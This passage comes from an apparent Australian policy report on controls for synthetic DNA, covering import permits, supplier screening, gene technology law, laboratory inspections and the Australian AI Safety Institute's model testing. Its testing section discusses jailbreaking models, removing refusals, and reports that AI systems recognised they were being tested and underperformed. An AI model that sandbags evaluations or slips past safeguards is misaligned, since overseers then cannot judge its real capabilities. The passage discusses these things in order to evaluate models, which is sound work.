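But DAFF already uses this kind of reasoning for other goods. Under one set of conditions in the Walter and Eliza Hall Institute's permit, DAFF required a manufacturer's statement that human tissue came only from people without a diagnosed or suspected listed disease. Tissue from someone who had not been examined might be free of disease, but DAFF could not know that. DAFF could apply the same reasoning to unscreened DNA. The Director may also consider anything else relevant about the goods or the applicant, so the decision does not have to depend only on the DNA itself.

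Toxins fit the Act less well, because they do not establish themselves or spread as diseases do. A condition that applied only to toxin sequences would be easier to challenge than one that covered every order, including those for toxin sequences.

Foreign suppliers might object if Australia required screening from them but not from Australian suppliers. The appropriate level of protection reflects Australia's obligations under a World Trade Organization agreement on health measures in trade, which limits unjustified discrimination between countries. This is one reason to consider domestic production at the same time, as requested in the letter.

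### One order under both sets of rules

Suppose a university researcher wants to import a gene from a common laboratory virus that a standard permit allows. The university probably already has a permit. DAFF's *Permit to import conditionally non-prohibited goods* (2025), for example, lets Macquarie University import multiple consignments of biological products from various exporters between June 2025 and June 2030. The researcher doesn't need DAFF's approval for each order, and DAFF may not know about an order until the parcel arrives.

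A university researcher sends a DNA sequence to an overseas supplier. The supplier makes the DNA and encloses a document stating what the sequence matches and that the DNA is purified and cannot replicate. If a biosecurity officer checks the parcel, the officer compares that document with the university's permit but has no reason to ask whether the supplier screened the order.

Under the letter's proposal, the difference would look like this:

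| Stage | Supplier that screens | Supplier that does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Before dispatch, today | Supplier checks the sequence, and the customer if there is a match | Supplier checks neither |
| At the border, today | Officer checks the permit and the description of the DNA | Officer checks the same documents |
| Before dispatch, with the condition | Supplier makes the same checks and provides proof that it screens | University has to choose another supplier or break its permit |
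| At the border, with the condition | Officer also checks the proof | Officer can hold the parcel, and DAFF can have it destroyed or sent back |

The letter does not specify what would count as proof of screening. The simplest version would be another line on the supplier's declaration, stating that it had screened the order. A supplier that wanted to keep its Australian customers could lie, and the officer could not detect this by examining the parcel. Testing the DNA would not help much either, because it would identify the sequence but not show whether anyone had checked it.

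DAFF could instead accept only suppliers that an independent body had certified. The new American policy should provide a list of certified suppliers once it takes full effect. An officer would then only have to compare the sender's name with the list, which is much easier than assessing a genetic sequence. Suppliers without American customers might never apply for certification, though, so DAFF would need another way to approve them. DAFF would also face the dilemma of whether to publish the list, which the American policy raises too.

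With either kind of proof, DAFF could catch some false claims by asking suppliers for the screening records for a sample of parcels, though a dishonest supplier might invent those too. Test orders would be harder to cheat on, because DAFF would see what the supplier actually did. The letter leaves all of this to "appropriate mechanisms", but I think these details matter more than the wording of the condition, because without real checks, the suppliers most likely to ignore the rule would also find it easiest to evade.

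A false declaration could be hard to punish. The permit holder is responsible for meeting the conditions, according to DAFF's *Update to BICON Import Permit Applications* (2026). If a foreign supplier lied, the university would have broken its permit, and Australian authorities might struggle to prosecute the supplier. Prosecutors would probably have trouble proving the more serious offence against a university that believed the supplier. The university could still face the offence that carries a fine of 60 penalty units, although an honest and reasonable mistake is normally a defence. DAFF's most useful penalty for the supplier would be to stop accepting its parcels.

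Different rules would apply to breaches if the Directors put the condition in the Determination instead. An importer who broke it to gain a commercial advantage, for example by avoiding the cost of complying, could face up to ten years in prison, 5,000 penalty units or both. But the Act exempts an importer who had no part in the breach, which would protect a university whose supplier had deceived it.

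Either version would make unscreened DNA harder to import, though neither would make a determined attacker obey the law. Honest laboratories would stop buying it, and parcels from unapproved suppliers would stand out more at the border. An attacker who switched to an approved supplier would have to get past its screening.

### The fit and proper person test

The letter describes this test as "a government background check that goes beyond provider screening". DAFF's *Fit and proper test for import permit applicants*, which it last updated in 2019, makes it sound more modest. Applicants fill in a questionnaire about themselves and their relevant associates, and declare that the answers are true. The questions cover:

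- breaches of Commonwealth law, particularly convictions involving honesty and integrity
- debts to the Commonwealth under biosecurity and some other laws
- permits and approvals that the government has suspended or revoked.

DAFF relies on applicants to make reasonable enquiries about their associates, though it may audit them. A "yes" answer leads to a closer look but not automatically to a refusal. The Director may take the result into account but does not have to.

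The test was designed to find importers who can't be trusted to follow biosecurity rules, and it probably does that reasonably well. It would be less likely to find someone planning a first attack, who may have no convictions, debts or revoked permits. The test also applies mainly when someone asks for a permit, so if a university's permit lasts five years, a student who joins in the third year could order DNA under it without DAFF assessing them.

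DAFF's definition of an associate could include that student, because it covers anyone in a position to control the goods. But a university might have hundreds of people who order DNA, and many would leave before the permit expired. Checking them all would be a substantial new task. Universities could do some of the checking, as they already know who works in their laboratories.

The law allows DAFF to use the test as the letter suggests, because section 530 of the Act, which appears in AustLII's *Fit and proper person test*, applies it to import permits. The test also applies to businesses that want approval to carry out biosecurity work themselves, and the page the signatories cited, DAFF's *Fit and proper person test*, is about those businesses.

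The letter does not define "higher-risk" DNA. DAFF could start with its existing permit categories and check most closely the people who want DNA that the standard permit excludes. These people already have to apply for a non-standard permit and wait for a detailed assessment, so checking them more closely would add relatively little to the process. This approach would miss people who use a standard permit to order something they shouldn't, and the screening condition would be more useful against them.

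### Whether researchers would bear no extra burden

According to the letter, screening would impose "no additional burden on Australian researchers, businesses, or the regulator", because suppliers do it digitally before dispatch. Sadler said in the press release on EIN Presswire that most Australian researchers already buy from suppliers that screen, so the change "wouldn't affect their work". This may well be true of most researchers, but neither the release nor the letter gives figures for Australian orders.

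A laboratory that already uses a screening supplier might only need to get one more statement from the supplier and keep it with its existing documents. Researchers are used to this sort of record-keeping. Even when DNA doesn't need a permit, the University of Adelaide's *Biosecurity Applications* tells them to save a copy of the BICON entry as evidence.

The effect on other laboratories could be much larger. Some may use a small supplier that is cheaper or makes something unusual. They would have to switch, or persuade the supplier to screen orders and provide proof. If DAFF made exceptions through non-standard permits, they would also have to wait for approval. Permit applications can take from 4 to 14 weeks, according to the University of New England's guidance, *Importing or Exporting Biological Materials*, so a single application could delay a PhD student's work for a good part of a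 semester.

The burden would grow most if DAFF required permits for all synthetic DNA to cover what is now exempt. Laboratories would then need permits for ordinary animal genes, which much everyday biology uses. Putting the screening condition in the Determination without requiring a permit would avoid most of this burden. A researcher ordering a mouse gene would need to use a supplier that meets the condition but would not have to apply to DAFF.

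The claim that the regulator would bear no burden is the hardest to defend, because the letter's proposals would give DAFF more work. DAFF would have to verify suppliers, write and publish criteria for the fit and proper person test, apply the test more often and carry out the review. It charges importers for assessing applications, so researchers could still end up paying for some of this work.

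This doesn't make the condition a bad idea. Checking a supplier's name is a small burden compared with the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and the signatories could have made a strong case by saying so. Instead, they promised there would be no burden, which gave any official who opposed the idea an easy objection.

### What has changed since May 2026

DAFF has changed the import rules for laboratory material since May, but the changes it announced in July and August did not add a screening requirement. The government may have replied to the letter's signatories privately, so the import rules are a better guide to its response than any such reply.

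In late May the Australian Centre for Disease Control added infection with Andes virus, a hantavirus, to the listed human diseases. DAFF's *Changes to the Listed Human Diseases Determination* (2026) notified importers of genetic material, among others, of the change. If a standard permit excludes DNA matching listed human diseases, it stops covering a virus's DNA once the virus is added to the list. The government can therefore restrict particular sequences quite easily. But the permit holder still has to prove compliance in the same way, and the change does not require the supplier to screen.

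In July DAFF consulted on its list of standard laboratory microorganisms and infectious agents, which contains more than 200 groups of organisms that laboratories can use without special biosecurity containment. DAFF's *115-2026* (2026) proposed 42 additions. The list also affects imports of some genetic material, including the viruses and other carriers that researchers use to move genes into cells. But the consultation was about which organisms to add, and DAFF did not raise screening DNA orders.

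DAFF adopted all 42 additions on 7 August, according to its *Additions to BICON Standard List of Laboratory Microorganisms and infectious Agents* (2026). It said it would notify existing permit holders that it intended to vary their permits, then notify them of its decision. They could keep importing in the meantime. The process took about a month from proposal to decision. A screening condition would probably take longer because it would be more controversial and would need a way to verify suppliers, but DAFF has a procedure for changing many permits at once.

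The most promising opportunity may be a review that DAFF started for other reasons. In March, before the letter, the government extended the rules for importing goods under section 174 until October 2031, to give the agriculture and health departments time to review them. In *Changes to determinations made under section 174 of the Biosecurity Act 2015* (2026), DAFF promised that interested parties could take part in the review, and expected to finish the first stage, on preliminary options for reform, by the end of 2026.

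Both departments whose Directors would have to agree to a general screening rule are involved in that review. But its purpose is to simplify the rules and remove unnecessary burdens on importers, so a new condition would go against that aim. Advocates would have a better chance if they could show that honest researchers would barely notice the condition. They might also propose simpler permits for laboratories that buy only from verified suppliers.

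## Regulating laboratories and DNA made in Australia

DAFF's import permits do not apply to DNA made in Australia, and they restrict only some of what a laboratory may do with imported DNA. The Gene Technology Act 2000 applies to genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and synthetic DNA is not normally an organism. A laboratory can therefore usually make it, store it or give it to another laboratory without telling the Gene Technology Regulator.

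### When laboratory work needs approval

The Act covers "dealings" with a GMO, such as making it, growing it or transporting it. Riskier dealings need more approval. *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes the current system and plans to change it.

A researcher who puts a harmless gene into a common laboratory strain of bacteria is probably doing exempt work if each vessel holds less than 25 litres. She does not need a licence, and the Regulator may never learn of the experiment.

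If a university researcher genetically modifies mice, or a virus that can no longer replicate, the project may count as a notifiable low risk dealing. Her university must be an accredited organisation, and its biosafety committee must assess the project before she starts. She will usually have to work in a facility that the Regulator has certified for a particular level of physical containment. The university notifies the Regulator but does not need approval for each project.

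Most other work needs a licence. The Regulator assesses the risks, prepares a plan to manage them and must be satisfied that the plan would protect people and the environment. For contained work with novel or high-risk organisms, the Regulator also consults a technical advisory committee. The current deadline for those decisions is 90 business days, which the department says is very hard to meet.

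Synthetic DNA comes under the Act when someone uses it to change or produce an organism, but not while it is only being stored. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Gene Technology Amendment (Minor Measures) Regulations 2025* (2025) clarified which uses count as gene technology. Since 26 February 2025, putting DNA into an organism has not counted if the DNA meets all three of these conditions: it does not alter the organism's genome, it cannot give rise to an infectious agent, and it cannot be transcribed (copied into RNA by the cell). Someone who puts DNA into cells to produce a virus is therefore using gene technology.

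In notes released by the Department of Home Affairs, officials said that the Act does not regulate "specific materials, actors or laboratories", which looks odd given the system of accredited organisations and certified facilities. In practice, the remark means that the Act applies when someone carries out an activity with a GMO, not simply because a material, person or laboratory is dangerous.

The gene technology rules apply to a laboratory that breeds fish with an added gene for fluorescence, but not to one that grows unmodified anthrax. Another law applies to the anthrax laboratory. The Regulator considers whether a licence applicant is suitable but does not vet everyone who works with modified organisms. The Act has no list of DNA sequences that people need permission to own.

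### Changes to the Act

The Act's definition of gene technology is mainly about modifying genes, because few people could make genes from scratch when Parliament passed it. Someone who built an exact copy of a natural virus entirely from synthetic DNA might argue that they had not modified anything. The government says the law was always meant to cover synthesis. The Department of Health's *Draft Gene Technology Amendment Bill*, a consultation paper from September 2024, proposes to settle this by defining gene technology as the "synthesis or modification of genes or other genetic material", with some exceptions. The definition of a GMO would also cover organisms produced by gene technology, according to the Home Affairs notes.

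A company that made synthetic DNA would be using gene technology under the new definition, but it would still need no approval, because the Act would require approval only for dealings with GMOs. The change would make it harder to argue that a virus built from synthetic DNA is not covered by the law.

The bill would also make storing, using or supplying a GMO a dealing in its own right. At present, use and supply count only when they are part of another dealing, and someone who only stores a GMO may need no authorisation. For biosecurity, the storage change may be as useful as the new definitions, because a modified virus that nobody is working on can still escape or be stolen.

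The planned changes to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001 would sort dealings by risk into those that need a licence, those that need a permit, notifiable dealings and non-notifiable dealings. Permits would suit work with well-established conditions, such as some clinical trials. Work that is now exempt would become non-notifiable and would still have no conditions. "Designated dealings" would always need a licence, even if they otherwise appeared harmless. They include work with animals that can give rise to infectious agents because they have been modified. The Regulator would have 120 business days, instead of 90, to decide on contained work with novel or high-risk organisms.

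Under the proposal, a novel dealing involves a GMO with a novel parent organism or a novel trait. The industry group CropLife Australia complained in its submission, *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026), that the government had not defined "novel". CropLife mainly wants lighter rules for gene-edited crops, but a clear definition would also help regulators classify organisms designed by AI, whose genomes might have no obvious parent.

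These would be the first major changes to the legislation in more than 20 years, according to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Act 2000*. The proposals began with a review in 2017. By February 2026 CropLife had counted nine public consultations and "numerous missed deadlines". The most recent consultation drew 50 submissions, most of which supported the main elements, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's June 2026 summary, *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*.

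In mid-2026 officials were still finalising the bill. Gene technology ministers from the Commonwealth, states and territories then had to endorse it before it could go to Parliament, according to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*. The government has proposed a 12-month commencement period, so laboratories may not have to follow the new rules before 2028. Some submissions criticised this period.

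The delay helps people who want controls on DNA made in Australia, because ministers could still add them to the bill. But the states would have to agree, and adding the controls could further delay a reform that is already years late.

### Dangerous agents, weapons and exports

The National Health Security Act 2007 would apply to the anthrax laboratory. Part 3 regulates "security-sensitive biological agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that the government considers most likely to be useful to terrorists. A laboratory that keeps a listed agent must register, follow security standards and report events such as loss or theft. For toxins, these duties apply only above a set quantity.

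Under Commonwealth regulations, the Gene Technology Regulator provides inspectors for this scheme and for checks on laboratories that hold poliovirus. The laws are separate, but the same inspectors may enforce more than one, which should help them notice a laboratory that follows one set of rules and ignores another.

Brendan Walker-Munro, the security researcher who signed the May 2026 letter, argues in The Conversation's *An illegal bioweapons lab was found in a Las Vegas garage* (2026) that the scheme controls pathogens by name and so misses newly invented ones. This is a real weakness, though a slightly altered version of a listed virus may still count as that virus. Listing by name also makes it easy for a laboratory to tell whether it has to register. A rule based on what an organism can do would cover more organisms but leave honest researchers less sure of their obligations.

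A short fragment of a listed virus's DNA generally would not trigger registration, because it is not the virus itself. It is less clear whether a complete genome from which someone could produce the virus would trigger it. American rules on dangerous agents expressly cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of certain viruses. Australia could adopt the same wording without regulating every fragment.

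The Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 makes it an offence to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of a type or quantity that has no peaceful justification, however they were made. The Act doesn't depend on a list of agents, so it covers a newly designed pathogen. Proving purpose is difficult because a fragment of DNA or a design on a laptop may look like ordinary research, though prosecutors could use either as evidence that someone was trying to develop a weapon. Prosecutors could also rely on terrorism offences, which cover some documents and objects connected with preparing a terrorist act, but these offences require a political, religious or ideological motive, which a lone attacker may not have.

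Export controls are broader than the other rules in one respect, because they apply to some DNA and some information. The Defence and Strategic Goods List sets out what people need permission to export, including certain pathogens, toxins and genetic elements. It also covers some technology for making them, although information that is already public and basic scientific research are generally exempt. An Australian company could therefore need permission to send a toxin gene to a customer in Jakarta but not to one in Brisbane.

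Much of the biological part of that list comes from the Australia Group, which Australia helped found in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, and still chairs. Members agree on common lists and put them into their own laws, but no treaty binds them. The Group's lists include larger DNA synthesisers and some of the software that runs them. The lists were not written with AI models in mind, and controls on software would probably not apply to an open-weight biological tool anyway, because anyone can download it.

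| Law | What triggers it | DNA fragments | Designs and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Technology Act 2000 | A dealing with a GMO | Only when someone uses them to modify or produce an organism | Not covered |
| National Health Security Act 2007 | Handling a listed pathogen, or enough of a listed toxin | Generally not covered | Not covered |
| Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 | Developing, making or keeping an agent with no peaceful justification | Possible evidence of an offence | Possible evidence of an offence |
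| Export controls | Exporting listed goods, or supplying listed technology | Some, if they come from listed pathogens or code for listed toxins | Some, unless already public |

### DNA made in Australia

None of these laws requires an Australian DNA supplier to screen its orders. A supplier may do so anyway, perhaps because it belongs to the industry consortium or sells to American researchers. But if DAFF required importers to use suppliers that screen, a customer who wanted to avoid screening could look for an Australian supplier that did not do it.

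A rule for Australian suppliers should be easier to enforce than the import condition. Inspectors could visit a supplier, read its records and place test orders, and a court could fine it for lying. The Commonwealth could probably rely on its constitutional power over corporations to regulate most of these businesses. It would need to give the job to an agency, but neither DAFF nor the Gene Technology Regulator has an obvious power to do it. The new law would also have to define "supplier", since the people who run a university facility that makes DNA for other departments may not think of it as one.

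The Gene Technology Act does not cover the purchase of a benchtop synthesiser because the machine contains no organism. Permits for biological material do not cover the purchase either. Using the machine to make DNA would count as gene technology under the draft bill, but the laboratory still wouldn't need approval until it used the DNA in an organism. Export controls apply only when someone sends one of the larger machines overseas.

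The government could use customs regulations to require permission to import certain machines. This would be a reasonable first step if most of them come from overseas, and the rules could also require new machines to have built-in screening, as the American policy will. The rules would not cover machines already in Australia, but universities could keep a register of those and have their biosafety committees decide who may use them. A register would cost little, although committees that mainly assess experiments would need to learn about DNA orders and customer checks.

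Customers of automated or "cloud" laboratories send instructions for experiments over the internet, and robots or staff carry them out. If the laboratory is in Australia and works with GMOs, the usual rules apply. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing proposes that most notifiable dealings be carried out only by an accredited organisation or someone that organisation has engaged. A remote customer might be neither, so responsibility would probably fall on the laboratory.

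That gives the laboratory a reason to understand what it is making, but the gene technology rules were not designed to make it investigate the customer's intentions. A customer could also split a project between several laboratories so that each received only a harmless part. The Gene Technology Act would not cover an Australian who used an overseas laboratory unless some of the work took place in Australia, and the customer would need to deal with DAFF only if biological material was brought into the country. A duty to check customers and keep records, similar to the one proposed for DNA suppliers, would suit these businesses better than another licence for the building.

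### Counting laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

In February 2026 American police raided a suspected illegal laboratory at a house in Las Vegas after two people became seriously ill. The FBI linked it to a laboratory that authorities had shut down in California in 2023, where Congress found more than 1,000 genetically modified mice and samples of several diseases. Walker-Munro used the case in his article to warn that the number of such laboratories in Australia was unknown.

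The same article is the source of the estimate that Australia has between 15 and 40 high-risk laboratories, meaning those that work on highly hazardous diseases. Walker-Munro took the figure from an unnamed study published in 2025. It is not an estimate of illegal laboratories, and many or all of those counted could be operating lawfully.

The range is wide partly because Australia does not publish a list of laboratories permitted to handle these diseases. The government may still have one, since laboratories must register to keep security-sensitive agents. High-containment laboratories are hard to count in other countries too. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of how countries certify such facilities, notes that no comprehensive international registry exists for laboratories at the two highest containment levels.

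Walker-Munro's criticism of this secrecy is reasonable, because outsiders cannot judge whether inspections are adequate without knowing how many laboratories there are. But a full list with addresses would also help a thief. The government could publish the number of registered laboratories and the inspection results for each type of facility, which would address most of the criticism without revealing locations.

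Neither publication nor more licensing would reveal a laboratory that has deliberately avoided registration. *From Reedley to Las Vegas*, a 2026 editorial on the American cases, blames regulatory gaps for letting unlicensed laboratories operate undetected. According to Walker-Munro, police found the Las Vegas laboratory through an anonymous tip. Australia might get similar tips from neighbours, landlords, waste contractors and equipment sellers, but they would have to recognise such a laboratory and know whom to call. Walker-Munro suggests that the Australian Centre for Disease Control could teach doctors and the public about these laboratories, which seems sensible and could start without a new law.

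His claim that people in Australia can buy synthetic DNA online "without even a permit" is true of DNA made in Australia, but only of some imported DNA.

### Inspecting the highest-containment laboratories

In *AI, Bioterrorism and the Urgent Need for Australian Action*, a November 2024 article in The Strategist, Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors called for the Regulator to inspect level-4 laboratories more often. These laboratories have the highest level of containment and hold viruses such as Ebola, Marburg and Nipah. Sadler wrote that Australia had four of about 51 in the world. King's College London's *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens* also counts four in Australia, and reports that three-quarters of the world's level-4 laboratories are in urban centres.

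According to Sadler, the Regulator inspects each laboratory every three years, when its certification comes up for renewal, and makes a few other visits to check compliance with particular licences. Between renewals, the laboratories submit annual reports from experts they appoint themselves. He is concerned that three years is a long time to rely on people chosen by the laboratory, even if they are competent.

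Most of his evidence is about how often accidents happen:

- The original SARS virus escaped from laboratories at least three times.
- A 2021 study found 71 high-risk incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to pathogens.
- An anonymous survey in Belgium recorded almost 100 laboratory-acquired infections in five years.

These figures show that accidents are a real problem, and the true numbers may be higher because laboratories often report accidents poorly. They do not show how often accidents happen in Australian level-4 laboratories or whether inspectors would have prevented them. The Belgian survey covered all kinds of infections caught in laboratories, many of which would have involved much less dangerous organisms.

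Sadler's best evidence is that tightly regulated American laboratories had an accidental infection rate 6.5 times lower than others. But those laboratories differ in more than how often they are inspected. They may also have better equipment, more experienced staff and stricter training, all of which could reduce infections. The comparison supports tight regulation as a whole, but the Regulator can't use it to decide whether to visit every year or every three years.

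He also argued that some of the technical requirements were out of date. The guidelines for level-4 facilities dated from 2007 and used an Australian standard for exhaust filters that a newer international standard had effectively replaced in 2016. He wrote that the old standard overestimates the effectiveness of HEPA filters, the very fine filters that trap airborne particles, by about half. That claim needs checking, because both standards are for general ventilation filters and HEPA filters have their own standards. The guidelines should be reviewed either way, because they have not changed in 17 years.

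The main argument against more frequent inspections is that inspectors might prevent more accidents by spending the same time at less secure laboratories with more staff and more experiments. The four level-4 laboratories already get more attention than almost any others. Annual visits would add only about eight inspections every three years, but each one takes up the time of the people who run the facility, and a laboratory that knows the date can prepare for it. Unannounced visits would be a better test of everyday practice, although inspectors would need safety training before entering a working level-4 area.

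More inspections would mostly improve biosafety. They could also deter staff from stealing pathogens if inspectors checked inventories as well as air filters. They would not affect someone who ordered DNA and worked at home. Sadler linked the proposal to AI by arguing that AI would lead more people to work with pathogens and so cause more accidents. That may be true of laboratories in general, but AI is unlikely to lead many new people to work in four highly restricted facilities.

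The gene technology reforms offer a chance to make some of these changes. Under the draft bill, the Regulator would set containment requirements for certified facilities in new rules, after a separate consultation. Those rules could replace the 2007 guidelines, and advocates could use the consultation to ask for unannounced visits and more frequent inspections.

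## Testing AI models for dangerous biological knowledge

An AI model's developer may not know how much virology the model has learned until somebody tests it. A government can find out by giving the model an exam, having experts question it at length, running trials with people, or trying to get past its safeguards. The Australian AI Safety Institute would be responsible for this work. It began testing models in 2026, but the projects it has made public are about other risks.

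### Four kinds of test

A question set, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, is the cheapest option. Once biologists have written the questions, testers can reuse them on each new model. They have to keep the answers secret, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. It scores 45%, but it is right on 75% of the questions it answers. Someone who got past its refusals might get correct answers to far more than 45% of the questions.

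In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as malicious users and work with the model for hours or days. An expert can follow up a vague answer, notice a confident mistake and judge whether the advice would help at the points where real projects tend to fail. The transcripts may be dangerous, so the staff need security clearances and secure computers. Few people have both a clearance and the right laboratory experience. The results also depend on the tester, because two virologists may disagree about whether the same advice was useful.

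Human trials, like the two studies of novices described earlier, are the slowest test. By the time the results of the laboratory trial in Massachusetts came out, better models were already available. A government could not run a trial for every new model, but occasional trials would help it work out what a high score on a question set means in practice.

To check safeguards, testers look for jailbreaks in the public version of the model, with its filters on. Security researchers can do most of this, but a biologist has to check the answers they obtain, because a jailbroken model may still be wrong. Determined testers often find a jailbreak eventually, so the time and skill needed to find one are more informative than whether one exists.

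| Test | Access to the model | People | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | A version that does not refuse | Biologists to write questions, engineers to run them | Measures knowledge, not what a person can do with it |
| Expert red-teaming | The same, for longer | Cleared specialists with laboratory experience | Depends on the experts' judgement |
| Human trial | Ordinary access, or a version without filters | Participants, supervisors, statisticians and an ethics committee | Slow and expensive |
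| Safeguard check | The public version, with the developer's permission | Security researchers, and a biologist to check answers | Goes out of date when the developer changes the filters |

A government needs to test both a model's knowledge and its safeguards. A model that knows a lot of virology and is easy to jailbreak is an urgent problem, but weak safeguards matter much less if the model knows very little. A low score can be misleading. Weatherall (2026) notes in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that, in some experiments, AI systems have recognised that they were being tested and underperformed. Testers can check for this by briefly training the model on similar questions and seeing whether its score jumps.

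Open-weight models are easier to test in one respect, because testers can download them without asking the developer and measure how much work it takes to remove the models' refusals. Testers need their own computers, which can be expensive for the largest models.

Specialised biological tools need different tests. Software can estimate whether a protein designed with these tools is likely to work, but only a laboratory test can confirm it, and no responsible tester would make a dangerous protein. Testers can use harmless proteins instead, but they must then judge how far the results apply to dangerous ones, which takes more biological expertise than marking exam answers.

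### A branch with four teams

The Institute is a branch of DISR's Technology and Digital Policy Division. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a partly redacted set of ministerial briefings, gives it three functions. It monitors and tests advanced AI, shares what it learns with other agencies and tracks their response, and works with experts and governments on how to manage AI. It has four teams:

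- Emerging AI Risks follows new developments and the harms they cause.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does research on safety.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and deals with outside experts and the intelligence community.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from regulators and tracks whether they have acted on known risks.

If the evaluation team found that a new model was unusually good at virology, the advisory team could tell the intelligence agencies. The regulatory team could tell DAFF and the OGTR, and later ask what they had done about it. The department expects the Institute to "help ensure no risks or harms are overlooked".

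But the Institute has no statutory powers, so it can't make a company hand over a model or make a regulator act on a warning. When the Australian Government announced the Institute in November 2025, it promised a "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". By February 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was telling the assistant minister that the Institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body".

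### What the Institute has done

The department planned to have in-house testing of frontier models working by 30 April 2026. ABC News (2026) reported that in late May the department was still describing the Institute as "operational soon". The assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said that by July the Institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month of operations. His speech (Charlton, *AI Safety Forum*) is the fullest official account of the Institute's work. The Institute therefore seems to have opened a month or two late, and testing with partners may not be the in-house capability the department had planned.

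Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, has led the Institute since May 2026. She previously worked on AI ethics and risk for the Queensland government and was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems. *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds that her first degree specialised in the philosophy and psychology of statistics, which is relevant to testing.

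Her staff include people who have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, according to Charlton. Professor Paul Salmon was due to start as safety science research lead in July. The Australian AI Safety Institute also advertised for a *Head of AI Safety Research and Testing* with experience in areas such as model evaluation, adversarial testing and the behaviour of AI agents. Someone with that background could run question sets and safeguard checks, but would need biologists to write the questions and judge the answers.

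Charlton described two projects. The Institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what goes wrong when many AI agents interact. For example, one agent might pass a malicious instruction to others without any single company being able to see the whole chain. The other project is on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. CSIRO leads it, with support from the Institute and British partners, and Charlton expected results later in 2026.

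Neither project is about biology. Charlton did list "the acceleration of bio risks" among the frontier risks the government takes seriously, because AI could spread dangerous knowledge to groups outside government control. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* describes joint tests with other countries on languages and on AI agents, including the risks of data leaks, fraud and cyber threats, but does not list a biological test.

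The Institute may be testing models for dangerous biological knowledge without saying so publicly. Publishing its questions would make them useless as a test, and publishing detailed results could show attackers which model to use. Partners may also share their findings on condition that Australia keeps them secret. The Institute works with the intelligence agencies and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber intelligence agency, so some of its work is probably classified.

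The government could still reveal more without helping an attacker. It could say whether the Institute tests models for biological risk, how many it has tested, whether it employs biologists, and which agencies receive the results. ABC News reported that the British institute was among the first to publish an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from public release as too dangerous. In their original announcement, the Australian ministers also promised technical assessments, published research and transparency.

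### How far the money goes

The Institute has $29.8 million over the four years from 2025–26, or about $7.5 million a year. From 2029–30 it will get $7.9 million a year. ABC News gives the four-year total as $29.9 million and Weatherall gives $29.4 million, but these differ from the department's figure by at most about $100,000 a year.

Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, compares this with funding in Canada, Singapore and Britain. The table's annual figure for Britain comes from EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a release from Australians for AI Safety, and is converted at about two Australian dollars to the pound.

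| Country | Reported funding | Australian dollars per year | Compared with Australia |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Australia | $29.8 million over four years | $7.5 million | 1 |
| Canada | About $50 million over five years | $10 million | 1.3 times |
| Singapore | About $11 million a year | $11 million | 1.5 times |
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | About $130 million | About 17 times |

Weatherall gives a different figure for Britain, about $460 million from its 2025 spending review, but doesn't say how many years it covers. That would be about $153 million a year over three years, or $115 million a year over four. Britain therefore spends roughly 15 to 20 times as much as Australia according to either source. The more useful finding may be that Britain is the exception, and that Australia is not far behind Canada and Singapore.

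These figures are secondhand, and exchange rates change. The budgets may also cover different things, since one institute may pay for its own computers while another borrows them. The Australian figure excludes whatever ASD and CSIRO spend on helping. Australia spends slightly more per person than Canada, but that is little help in judging whether its budget is adequate, because testing a model costs the same whatever the country's size.

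None of the figures shows how much money goes to biology. If the four Australian teams shared the budget equally, the evaluation team would have a little under $1.9 million a year. Assuming each employee costs $200,000, that would pay for nine people and leave almost nothing for computers. Those nine would also have to cover cyberattacks, agents and alignment. Two or three full-time biologists would be a big commitment for a team of that size, and it probably couldn't afford a trial like the one in Massachusetts without outside money.

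### Using other countries' tests

Australia's most important testing partner is Britain. Charlton and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The institutes agreed to share research and information about what frontier models can do, and to develop good testing practice together, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. They may also exchange staff. Their joint research will include new ways of measuring and managing risks, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

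The British announcement refers repeatedly to cybersecurity and does not mention biology. However, Charlton noted that the British institute's research agenda for 2025 included "dual-use science", which people can use for good or harm. He also said that agreements with Britain and Canada gave the Australian institute access to shared testing methods and intelligence. Biological results could therefore reach Australia, though neither government has announced that they do.

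Australia is also a founding member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In one joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, members checked how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Australia drew on researchers from CSIRO and the University of New South Wales, the Gradient Institute and two private companies, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise is relevant to biology because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language.

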